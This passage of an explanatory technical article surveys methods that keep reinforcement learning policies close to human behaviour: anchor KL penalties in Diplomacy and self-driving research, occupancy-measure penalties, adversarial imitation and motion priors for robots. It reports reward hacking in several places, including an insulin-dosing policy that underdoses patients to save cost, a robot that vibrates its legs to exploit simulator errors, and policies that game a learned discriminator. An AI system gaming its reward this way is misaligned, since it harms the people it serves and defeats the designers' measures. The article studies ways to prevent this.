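| Imitation loss and path penalty | 4.91 | 2,842 | 96.54 |

The log-likelihood is higher when the policy is more likely to do what the human did in the same situation. The imitation loss raised it by 10.5, which on the usual natural-log scale multiplies the typical likelihood of the human's action by about 36,000. The loss also made laps 0.06 seconds slower, about the same as the variation between training runs. Adding the human laps to the buffer as well made little further difference.

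The policy's actions were compared with the professional's only in situations from the professional's own laps. They matched closely there, but the policy took a different path round the track, and the imitation loss hardly changed that path. On most of the lap, the policy was probably in situations where it had no human action to copy, which would explain how it could match the professional so closely in the comparison and still lap 1.6 seconds faster.

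The path penalty cut the deviation from the professional's line by more than 99% and made the car slightly faster. Subosits and colleagues conclude that this line was a little better than the one the policy had found on its own. The laps in the buffer already contained the professional's line, but the policy followed it only when the reward penalised leaving it.

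## How does a penalty for departing from human behaviour work?

With the imitation loss of Subosits and colleagues, the racing policy had no human action to copy once the car left the professional's line. An *anchor policy*, a network cloned from human recordings and then frozen, avoids this problem. It gives a probability for every action in any situation, including situations nobody recorded, so training can penalise the policy being trained for differing from the anchor wherever it goes.

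### Two stages and one loss

Cornelisse and colleagues first fit the anchor by behavioural cloning. They adjust its network to minimise the sum of

−log τ(a | o)

over all recorded pairs of an observation o and a human action a. Here τ(a | o) is the probability that the anchor gives to the human's action. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Fitting stops when 100 passes through the data bring no improvement on recordings held back for checking, and the anchor never changes again.

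A second network, the policy π, then learns by self-play. It starts from random values and not from the anchor's weights, so the human influence comes entirely from the penalty. Training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ × E[KL(τ(· | o), π(· | o))]

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. KL(τ, π) is the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities for one observation, with the anchor first. E means the average over the observations that the policy itself meets while driving, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Written out, the loss has four parts:

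| Part of the loss | What reduces it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | making actions more likely if they did better than expected, and less likely if they did worse | 1 |
| Value term | predicting returns more accurately | 2 |
| Entropy term | spreading probability over more actions, so that the policy keeps experimenting | 0.001 |
| Anchor penalty | bringing the action probabilities closer to the anchor's | 0.075 |

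The only part of KL(τ, π) that training can change is −Σ τ(a | o) log π(a | o), summed over all actions. This has the same form as the cloning loss, with the anchor's probabilities in place of the recorded action, so the second stage continues the cloning, but in situations the policy itself reaches. If the car swerves towards the kerb, the penalty compares its next action with what the anchor would do there. The penalty's weight stays the same throughout training, so the human influence doesn't fade as it can when a policy only starts from a clone.

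### From Diplomacy to driving

The method comes from work on games, above all Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously. Players can rarely win without help from others. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to recognise offers of cooperation from the moves alone.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied an anchor penalty while a program was searching for its next move. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended it to self-play training. In both, each player maximises

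u(π) − λ × KL(π, τ)

where u is the expected score. AlphaStar had used a similar penalty, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that such penalties had mostly served to help exploration and speed up learning. They wanted an agent that could predict people and cooperate with them.

The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus uses several weights for the penalty. Before most moves, it works out a policy for all seven players over many rounds of simulation, and in each round every player draws a weight at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent then chooses its own move with a weight of 0.0001. At a weight of 0.1, a move that people choose once in a thousand times must raise the expected score, which lies between 0 and 1, by about 0.62 to become as likely as a move they choose half the time. At 0.0001, it must raise the score by only about 0.0006. The agent therefore models the other players as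 behaving more or less like people, while the penalty hardly restricts its own choice.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus, an agent trained with this penalty, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14%, and they ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. An agent trained by self-play without human data averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, but it scored far higher than the agent trained without human data.

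Starting from human data was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people. The same researchers also trained an agent that started from a cloned policy but had no penalty, and its play moved away from human play as training went on. With the same search method at test time, it was far worse than the anchored agent at predicting human moves and at scoring against human-like opponents.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the penalty to self-play driving in 2024, in a method called HR-PPO (for "human-regularized"). Their loss is a weighted average, (1 − λ) × L_PPO + λ × KL(τ, π), with λ set to 0.06. The driving policies do no search and use a single value of λ. One network controls every car, so it has to both drive well and drive like a human, whereas Diplodocus can handle these two tasks separately.

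### Failures that nobody listed

People rarely reverse, cut through gardens or drive round the line at a red light, so the anchor gives these actions low probabilities. The loss penalises a policy that gives them high probabilities, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate each one and write a term for it.

The penalty also depends on the situation. A fixed penalty for reversing applies even when a car is backing out of a parking space, as in the earlier example. An anchor fitted to human drivers would give reversing a high probability there and a low one on the open road. This works only if the recordings include parking, and half an hour of driving may not.

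Some algebra shows how the penalty can replace missing reward terms. With the trained policy first, as in Diplomacy, maximising u(π) − λ × KL(π, τ) is the same as maximising

u(π) + λ × (average of log τ(a) over the policy's actions) + λ × (entropy of π)

The middle term acts as an extra reward equal to λ times the logarithm of the action's human probability. An action that people take half the time is penalised by 0.69λ, and one they take one time in a thousand by 6.9λ. If people choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with how much they value them, the logarithm of the human probability equals that value, apart from a scale factor and a constant. That value includes comfort, courtesy and anything else drivers care about, even if nobody could have written it down.

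That assumption is strong, because people also act from habit and inattention, and the anchor copies those too. Cornelisse and Vinitsky themselves doubt whether the penalty can make up for missing reward terms. They note that the research on games had the true reward, the score, while a driving reward leaves out much of what matters.

The case for the penalty is stronger where the human way and a non-human way earn the same reward. The best policy is then the anchor itself, however small the penalty's weight, because departing from it incurs the penalty without earning more reward. This covers ties such as which side to pass a stopped van on. The penalty should also help with conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. In self-play every car has the same penalty, which favours the human side from the first step, before chance can lead the group to settle on the other.

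Both driving papers tracked the divergence from the anchor during training. With the penalty, it stayed low, as expected, since training directly reduces it. Without the penalty, it kept rising, even though both kinds of policy became about equally good at reaching their goals. A policy can therefore keep moving away from human driving long after it has learned to drive well.

### Which policy comes first

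The Diplomacy researchers put the trained policy first in the divergence, and both driving papers put the anchor first. A simplified example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the car whose goal lies behind it makes only one choice for the whole drive, to go forward or to reverse. Human drivers go forward with probability 0.999 and reverse with probability 0.001. Reversing earns 0.264 more than going forward, as in the earlier example. Let p be the probability that the trained policy reverses.

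With the trained policy first, training maximises

0.264p − λ × [p ln(p / 0.001) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.999)]

At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = (0.001 / 0.999) × exp(0.264 / λ)

Each action's probability is proportional to its anchor probability times exp(value / λ), where λ is the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of reversing by exp(2.64), or about 14. This raises them from about 0.001 to 0.014, so the car reverses 1.4% of the time. A weight of 0.03 multiplies the odds by exp(8.8), or about 6,600, and the car reverses 87% of the time.

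With the anchor first, training maximises

0.264p − λ × [0.001 ln(0.001 / p) + 0.999 ln(0.999 / (1 − p))]

and setting the slope to zero gives

0.264 × p × (1 − p) = λ × (p − 0.001)

| Weight λ | Reversing, trained policy first | Reversing, anchor first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 87% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The anchor-first penalty is much weaker at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 because it weights each action by its human probability, so reversing adds little to it. At a weight of 0.1, a policy that goes forward only 38% of the time incurs a penalty of about 0.10 but gains 0.16 by reversing the rest of the time.

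How rare the action is among people therefore matters much less with the anchor first. If people reverse once in a million times instead of once in a thousand, a weight of 0.03 lowers the policy's probability of reversing from 87% to 0.7% with the trained policy first, but leaves it at 89% with the anchor first. As long as the weight λ is clearly below the 0.264 gained by reversing, the probability with the anchor first is close to 1 − λ / 0.264, whatever the human probability. Suppressing a rare action with the anchor first therefore requires a weight larger than the gain from that action.

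Putting the anchor first makes the policy keep some of the variety in human behaviour, which a designer may want when simulating realistic traffic. If half of all drivers pass the van on the left and half on the right, a policy that always goes left incurs a penalty of only 0.69λ when the trained policy comes first. When the anchor comes first, the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of going right approaches zero.

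Jacob and colleagues used both directions, because the standard search method for chess and Go corresponds roughly to the anchor-first penalty. They report that the exact form mattered less than having a reasonable penalty. That fits the table if researchers tune the weight for each direction, since 0.3 with the anchor first is about as strict here as 0.1 with the trained policy first. But they were searching for moves in games, not training drivers.

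All these percentages come from a one-step simplification, but a real drive contains many choices, so they can't predict how often a real policy would reverse. If the algorithm counted the penalty as part of the return, with the trained policy first, a car that always reversed would incur a penalty of 6.9λ at each of 40 steps, or about 229λ after discounting. A weight of only 0.0012 would then cancel the gain. The loss of Cornelisse and colleagues doesn't work this way, since the penalty at each step affects only the action at that step. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also rescale their estimates of how much better each action did than expected before they apply the weight, so their 0.06 is in different units and can't be compared with the weights in the table.

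### Choosing the weight

If the weight is too small, the policy drifts towards whatever earns the most reward, and if it is too large, the policy copies the anchor's mistakes. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.2 and got the best overall results at 0.06, where the driving was much closer to the human recordings and the share of cars reaching their goals fell by only about one percentage point. Cars left the road more often as the weight increased, presumably because the policy was copying the anchor, which left the road in 11% of scenarios when it drove by itself. Some of the anchor's errors came from the data. When the researchers replayed the recorded human actions, the car left the road in 5% of scenarios, and in 9% once acceleration and steering were rounded to the coarse grid that the policy used.

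A larger penalty weight doesn't always make a policy more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues took chess programs cloned from players of a given rating and let them search ahead before moving, with a setting that controls how closely the search keeps to the clone. They measured how often the program's preferred move matched the one the human had played.

| Setting (higher keeps closer to the clone) | Players rated about 1100 | Players rated about 1900 |
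|---|---|---|
| Clone alone, no search | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% |

The differences are small but well outside the margin of error at the stronger players' best setting. Strong players plan ahead, and a clone that only imitates their moves misses part of that planning. Letting the clone pursue reward to some extent restores the missing part, and the best penalty is weaker for the stronger players.

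In Diplomacy, search with a penalty weight of 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against copies of it. With a weight of 0.001, search predicted human moves better and scored higher than it did without a penalty. A mild penalty therefore doesn't have to lower the score, at least when the other players behave like people.

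Theory is of little help in choosing the penalty weight λ. Jacob and colleagues prove that the divergence from the anchor ends up no larger than about D / λ, where D is the largest possible reward. The policy could always copy the anchor and incur no penalty, so its penalty will never exceed the reward it can gain. But with D at 1 and λ at 0.1, the limit is 10, which would allow a policy to always take an action that people take once in 22,000 times.

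An algorithm can also adjust the penalty's weight automatically. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2021) set a limit of 0.8 on the average divergence, with the trained policy as the first argument. The weight rises while the divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below. They compared this method with a fixed weight of 0.002 on a simulated left turn across heavy traffic, and the two performed equally well. The designer still has to choose the limit, but changing the scale of the reward doesn't change what the limit means.

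An operator could also choose the weight after training. The simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues can include the weight in the policy's observation, so one network could learn to drive under many weights. They kept the weight fixed in their experiments, so they did not test this.

### Situations missing from the recordings

The anchor gives probabilities for every situation, but they may be inaccurate for situations missing from its training data. Self-play produces many such situations, especially early on, when a nearly random policy leaves cars facing the wrong way or halfway onto the pavement. The recordings of careful drivers contain almost nothing similar.

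An anchor that spread its probability widely in such cases would do little harm, because it would not penalise any reasonable action much. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured this spread in their anchor using entropy, which is zero when one action has all the probability and 6.48 when all 651 actions are equally likely. Entropy averaged 0.10 for cars and scenes that the anchor had trained on and about 0.26 for others, equivalent to choosing evenly among 1.1 and 1.3 actions. The anchor's probabilities were therefore slightly more spread out in new situations, but still highly concentrated. The new situations also came from ordinary recorded traffic, so the test is weak evidence of how the anchor would treat a car facing backwards.

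Huang and colleagues designed their anchor to be less confident where it has no data. They trained five networks on the same demonstrations, with different random starting values and the data in a different order. Each outputs a bell curve over target speeds and lane changes. In familiar situations the five tend to agree, because the data determine the answer. Elsewhere they are more likely to disagree, and the combined curve becomes wider:

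combined variance = average variance of the five curves + variance of their five centres

Suppose each of the five curves has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where −1 is a standstill and 1 is 10 metres per second. If their centres coincide, the combined standard deviation is also 0.1. If the centres are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, it is 0.57. Under a divergence limit of 0.8, a policy whose curve is as wide as the combined one could then aim for a speed 3.6 metres per second away from the anchor's, compared with 0.6 when the centres coincide. The policy can therefore depart further from the anchor where the human data offer less guidance. Huang and colleagues report that this combined anchor gave better results in training and testing, especially on harder tasks.

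Cornelisse and colleagues used a single network, and their anchor drove poorly. It was fitted to 30 minutes of data and scored 0.37 when it controlled one car among recorded human traffic, while the policy trained with it scored 0.968. They say reinforcement learning must be correcting some of the anchor's mistakes, but it is unclear how, or how much the result depends on the anchor's quality.

The reward probably corrects many of the anchor's mistakes. If the policy follows the anchor into a crash, it loses a point and fails to reach its goal, which can easily outweigh a small penalty for departing from the anchor. The policy's improvement may also help, because a car that drives more like a person encounters more of the situations that the recordings cover, where the anchor is more reliable. But the reward can correct only mistakes that it measures. If the anchor brakes too late for a passenger's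 comfort but still stops in time, braking earlier would earn the policy no more reward and would increase its penalty.

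## What if every single action looks human but the whole course does not?

An anchor penalty compares a policy with human behaviour one action at a time, so it can miss differences that build up over a whole run. Suppose that at each step a car has a 1% chance of turning onto a muddy track, where it gets stuck for good. Over a run of 80 steps, its chance of getting stuck is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. If human drivers make the same turn once in 10,000 steps, they get stuck in about 0.8% of their runs. But the KL divergence between the two policies at each step before the turn is just 0.036 with the trained policy first, and 0.009 with the human policy first.

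A course of actions can go badly wrong even when no single action is unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulator in which a policy sets insulin doses for patients with type 1 diabetes. The true aim was the patients' health, but the reward prioritized saving money on insulin. One policy chose doses close to those of the reference policy but tended to give slightly less, and its patients' typical blood sugar was far outside the healthy range.

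A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each reduced dose leaves the patient's blood sugar 1 milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) higher than the usual dose would, and the body removes 1% of any excess before the next dose. The excess would grow until the body removed as much as each reduced dose added. This happens at 100 mg/dL, which would roughly double a healthy level of 100 mg/dL.

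The racing policy of Subosits and colleagues, which copied the professional's actions but not the professional's line, showed a similar gap.

### Where a policy spends its time

To catch such differences, a designer can compare where two policies spend their time as well as what they do at each step. The *occupancy measure* of a policy gives the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

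μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × (P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1. In the muddy track example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, the trained policy spends about 50% of its time stuck and the human policy about 1%, although their action probabilities on the road differ by only one percentage point.

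*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an older result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A policy that perfectly matched a driver's occupancy measure would therefore also choose actions as she does. A policy's return also depends only on its occupancy measure, because the return is a constant times the average reward over the states and actions visited.

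### A guarantee against reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure to define a proxy reward precisely. They rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's occupancy measure. The correlation r is the average product of the two rescaled rewards, and a reward counts as a proxy if r is above 0. The two rewards can still disagree by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches, such as a car parked on an on-ramp.

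Their main theorem limits the harm that such disagreements can do:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains compare the trained policy with the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' occupancy measures, which give the share of time each policy spends in each state-action pair. To calculate it, one divides the trained policy's share by the base policy's for each pair, averages this ratio over the trained policy's visits, and subtracts 1. It is 0 when the two policies behave identically.

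Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the square-root term is √(0.36 × 4) = 1.2, and the true reward must have risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations.

| Chi-squared divergence | Lower limit on the true gain |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.375 |
| 6.25 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 |

At a divergence of 9 the guarantee no longer holds, because the true reward may have risen or may have fallen by as much as 0.375. The muddy-track example compares how much of its time each policy spends on the road and how much it spends stuck. The divergence between the two policies on this measure is about 24.5, so the proxy would have to rise by about three standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything.

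The proof splits the rescaled proxy into r times the rescaled true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Switching to another policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most √χ² times the remainder's standard deviation under the base policy. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

The theorem requires the trained policy to avoid everything that the base policy never does, because otherwise the divergence is infinite. A designer also can't calculate r without knowing the true reward, so r would have to be estimated. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some cases the lower limit can never rise above zero, even though a policy exists that is better under both rewards.

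They also prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give a guarantee of this kind, however the designer measures or scales the divergence. Their proof uses two situations, where a policy can move from the first to the second but not back. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and at each step the base policy moves on with a probability of 1% and another policy with 2%. The base policy spends about half its discounted time in each situation, while the other spends about two-thirds in the second. If the proxy reward is higher in the second situation and the true reward is higher in the first, the other policy earns more proxy reward but less true reward. With a discount factor closer to 1, an arbitrarily small difference in action probabilities can produce the same shift in time. A per-action penalty may still work well on a particular task.

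### A network that tells two policies apart

A per-action penalty is easy to calculate because both networks output their action probabilities. Neither network outputs its occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a *discriminator*, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They run both policies, collect the states and actions, and train the discriminator to give high numbers to the trained policy's and low numbers to the base policy's. The best possible output for a given state and action is the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of time the two policies spend on it. In the insulin simulator, the discriminator's output matched the exact value well.

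At each step, they subtract from the proxy reward

λ × (ratio of the two shares) / √χ²

where λ is the penalty's weight. The trained policy on the muddy track spends about 51 times as much of its time stuck as the human policy does, so each stuck step subtracts about 10λ, compared with 0.1λ for a step on the road. A KL version of the penalty subtracts λ times the logarithm of the ratio, which is only 3.9λ for a stuck step. The chi-squared version therefore punishes behaviour that is very rare under the base policy much more heavily.

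Because this penalty is part of the reward, training also discourages earlier actions that led to the penalised state. The anchor penalty of Cornelisse and colleagues does not have this effect.

### Traffic and insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on several tasks. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. Each entry is the median of five training runs with the best penalty weight they tried, followed by the standard deviation across the runs.

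| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −599.0 ± 1.6 |
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Per-action penalty, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −73.4 ± 8.3 |
| Per-action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −74.8 ± 11.8 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −48.9 ± 0.5 |
| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −47.6 ± 0.6 |
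| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −43.4 ± 0.8 |

With insulin, the per-action penalties prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In traffic, the better per-action penalty closed 73% of the gap and the occupancy penalty 84%. The difference was much smaller there, plausibly because a car can only block an on-ramp by stopping where drivers keep moving, which is conspicuous, whereas a slightly reduced dose looks almost normal every time.

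Policies in both tasks began training from the base policy's weights, but those trained without a penalty still produced poor results. This is further evidence that a good starting point doesn't prevent reward hacking.

The results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. In traffic, halving the best weight for the chi-squared occupancy penalty lowered the median only to −1.35, but the standard deviation jumped from 0.06 to 30, so at least one of the five runs must have performed very badly. At a quarter of the best weight, the median was −54. The researchers could choose the best weight because they could measure each policy's true reward. A designer who has only the proxy would need another way to choose, such as watching the policies drive.

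Only the traffic experiment uses a base policy that stands for human behaviour, and it does so indirectly, because the policy clones the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how people follow other cars, rather than recordings of real drivers. The insulin base policy clones an automatic controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. In a third task, controlling lockdowns in a simulated pandemic, the base policy imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones. The best occupancy penalty gave a modest improvement in that task, and the per-action penalties gave almost none.

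These experiments measure commuting time and health, so they are evidence about reward hacking in general. They don't show whether the cars drove more like people.

### Learning the standard from recordings

A discriminator can also compare a policy directly with recordings, without a base policy. Ho and Ermon used this idea to imitate an expert when no other reward was available. In their method, *generative adversarial imitation learning*, the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks.

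Ho and Ermon arrived at this by studying an older approach that infers a reward to explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. They prove that if the inferred reward is unrestricted, the resulting policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. But a finite set of recordings leaves out most of what an expert might do, and a policy that matched the recordings exactly could never do any of what they omit. They therefore penalise differences smoothly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes the resulting method as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which compares each with the average of the two, while also rewarding the policy for keeping some variety in its actions.

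*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* applied the method to recordings from two Californian highways, 45 minutes from each. The policy earned

−ln(1 − D)

at each step, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human produced the state and action. A value of 0.1 earns 0.11 points, 0.5 earns 0.69 and 0.99 earns 4.6. According to the paper, the resulting policies outperformed both cloned policies and rule-based controllers in realistic simulations, and they crashed and left the road less often than earlier policies that learned by imitation.

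The researchers did not leave every rule to the learned reward, even though the recordings were supposed to supply the standard. They ended a simulation early if the car crashed, left the road or drove in reverse. Because the reward above is always positive, a car that reversed lost all the points it could still have earned, so the simulator itself penalized reversing.

### A style reward for legged robots

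Recordings of movement often show how a body moved but not which commands its muscles or motors received. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) therefore compares *state transitions* (pairs of consecutive states) instead of state-action pairs. In *AMP* (2021), Peng, Ma and colleagues used this kind of comparison to animate simulated characters. They kept a simple reward for the task, such as making progress through an obstacle course, and added a learned reward for moving in the style of the recordings. The learned reward comes from a discriminator they call an *adversarial motion prior*.

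Earlier methods made a character follow one recorded movement at a time. This required a hand-written measure of how far the character's pose was from the recording, and often a separate program to choose the recording. A motion prior needs neither, and it also lets the character combine movements or depart from them when the task requires it.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, took the method to a real four-legged robot. Their reference was 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing (moving both legs on one side together), trotting, cantering and turning in place, so the standard here is a dog's and not a human's. They adapted the dog's movements to the robot's body and trained the discriminator to output 1 for the dog's transitions and −1 for the robot's. The style reward is

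r = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

where D is now the discriminator's output. An output of 1 earns the full point, 0 earns 0.75 and −1 earns nothing. An output of 3 also earns nothing, so the policy can't raise its reward by pushing the output ever higher, as it can with the driving formula. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a reward for moving and turning at the commanded speed.

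The researchers compared this with two alternatives in simulation. One replaced the style reward with 13 hand-written terms from earlier work, including penalties for torque, changes in action and hitting things with the body. The other had no style reward. Energy use in the table is mechanical power divided by weight and speed.

| Style reward | Speed when told 0.8 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Energy use at 0.8 m/s | Energy use at 1.6 m/s |
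|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the dog | 0.77 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.88 | 1.67 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| None | 0.82 | 1.61 | 8.00 | 5.18 |

Of the three policies, the one without a style reward scored highest on following the speed commands, but its behaviour was clearly improper. It moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator, and the researchers considered it too dangerous for the real robot.

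Across the four speeds tested, the policy with the learned style used between 21% and 32% less energy than the one with hand-written terms, and followed commands about as accurately. On the real robot, it changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, much as a dog would. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy saves energy because it imitates a dog, whose way of moving evolved over millions of years. This explanation is plausible, but they compared the learned style with only one set of hand-written terms, and better-tuned terms might have narrowed the gap.

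### From dogs to humanoids

Researchers have since applied motion priors widely to humanoid robots, whose bodies are a much better fit for human recordings. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 recordings of people dodging to teach a robot to avoid flying objects, with the same reward formula as the robot dog. It has a separate discriminator for each of four directions, so a robot dodging left earns no style reward for resembling someone dodging backwards. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also keeps the formula, apart from a scaling factor. It uses one discriminator for walking and another for getting up after a fall, and both compare sequences of five states instead of two.

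Hand-written reward terms are still in use. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) trains a humanoid with decorative outer shells, combining a motion prior with rewards for smooth joint movement and for protecting the shells. Tests that removed each group of terms in turn found every group critical. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) keeps terms for smoothness, posture, energy and falls. A motion prior can clearly shorten the list of hand-written terms, but engineers building real robots still seem to want some of them.

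### Unstable training and a standard that can be gamed

A discriminator makes training harder to control. Peng and colleagues warn that adversarial learning can be "notoriously unstable", because the policy and its reward change together. If the discriminator improves too quickly, it may give everything the policy does a low score, and the scores then don't show which changes would help. If the discriminator's output changes steeply around the recorded movements, the policy may overshoot them.

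Escontrela and colleagues added a *gradient penalty*, which discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output near the recorded movements. Later methods still need such measures. *DAMP* (2026), another humanoid method, uses a gradient penalty and also adjusts the balance between task and style during training. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) lists gradient penalties and limits on output size among the usual ways to stabilise a discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap their own penalty because the discriminator's term sometimes grew out of control.

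The policy can also exploit the discriminator, since a learned style reward is only a proxy for natural movement. Continuing to train the discriminator gives some protection that a fixed reward lacks. If the policy finds a strange movement that earns a high style reward, the discriminator's next training batch includes that movement as an example of the policy's behaviour, and the reward for it should fall.

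A mild form of the problem appears when several recorded styles suit the same task. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the policy may then use whichever style is easiest, or a hybrid of them all. *T-GMP* (2026) describes distinct styles collapsing into one, and gives the discriminator a map of the local terrain so that the policy is rewarded for a style suited to stairs, for example, only on stairs.

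Another limit is that most motion priors compare only positions and speeds, so a robot can earn a high style reward while pressing on the ground with forces that no person would use. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator momentum and contact forces instead, and takes its reference movements from an optimisation program rather than from people. The humanoid withstood pushes about 17% stronger, recovered in 48% less time and followed speed commands with 35% less error than with an ordinary motion prior.

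The same limit applies to the course as a whole. Matching an occupancy measure means matching the policy only if the comparison covers the full state. The discriminators in *Humanoid Dodgeball* receive only the positions of the robot's joints at two consecutive moments. A robot that walked in circles all day with a perfectly human gait could earn a full style reward, because the discriminator's input would not show where the robot had been.

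## How much human data is needed, and what does it change?

An anchor penalty needs human recordings only to fit the anchor. In the driving experiments, half an hour of recordings produced most of the measured benefit. Much of the evidence comes from *human replay*, a test in which the policy controls one car while the other road users follow recorded human paths.

### Half an hour of driving in 2024

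Cornelisse and Vinitsky fitted their anchor to 30 minutes of driving from 200 traffic scenes, and used the same 200 scenes for self-play. Their simulator ran at about 2,000 steps a second, and training for 140 million steps took five days. They then tested the policies in human replay on 10,000 new scenes, controlling one randomly chosen car in each.

| Policy | Reached its goal | Hit another vehicle | Left the road |
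|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play, reward only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play, reward and anchor penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty almost halved collisions, but only to the level of the anchor, which drove poorly. The anchored policy reached its goal far more often than the anchor did, but it left the road more often than the reward-only policy.

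The penalty helped most where cars had to interact. In the training scenes, 73% of the recorded cars never crossed another car's path. When paths did cross, the reward-only policy collided in 40% to 65% of cases. The anchored policy's collision rate was only about 5 to 8 percentage points higher than when it drove among copies of itself.

The same experiment suggests that the reward-only policy used something close to bang-bang control, with nearly full throttle or full braking most of the time. When it drove every car in the training scenes, its acceleration differed from the human driver's by an average of 3.93 m/s², and the simulator limited both acceleration and braking to 4 m/s². If the human drivers accelerated or braked at an average of 0.5 m/s², the policy must have averaged at least 3.4 m/s². Cornelisse and Vinitsky don't report how often it reached the limits. The penalty reduced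 the average difference to 2.09 m/s², not far above the anchor's 1.71 m/s².

All these figures come from one training run of each kind. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also repeated the training ten times on 50 scenes, apparently with the policy controlling every car. In those runs the anchored policies did slightly worse, colliding in 5.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the unanchored ones. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes from the human-replay test, for which they report no repeated runs.

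### From ten minutes to thirty hours

Two years later, a much faster simulator allowed Cornelisse and colleagues to train for 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They used up to 50,000 scenes for self-play and fitted a separate anchor to each of four amounts of human driving data. The table shows human-replay results on 10,000 new scenes. A collision counts as at-fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving towards it.

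| Human driving used | Score | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 0.941 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.968 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.973 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.976 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

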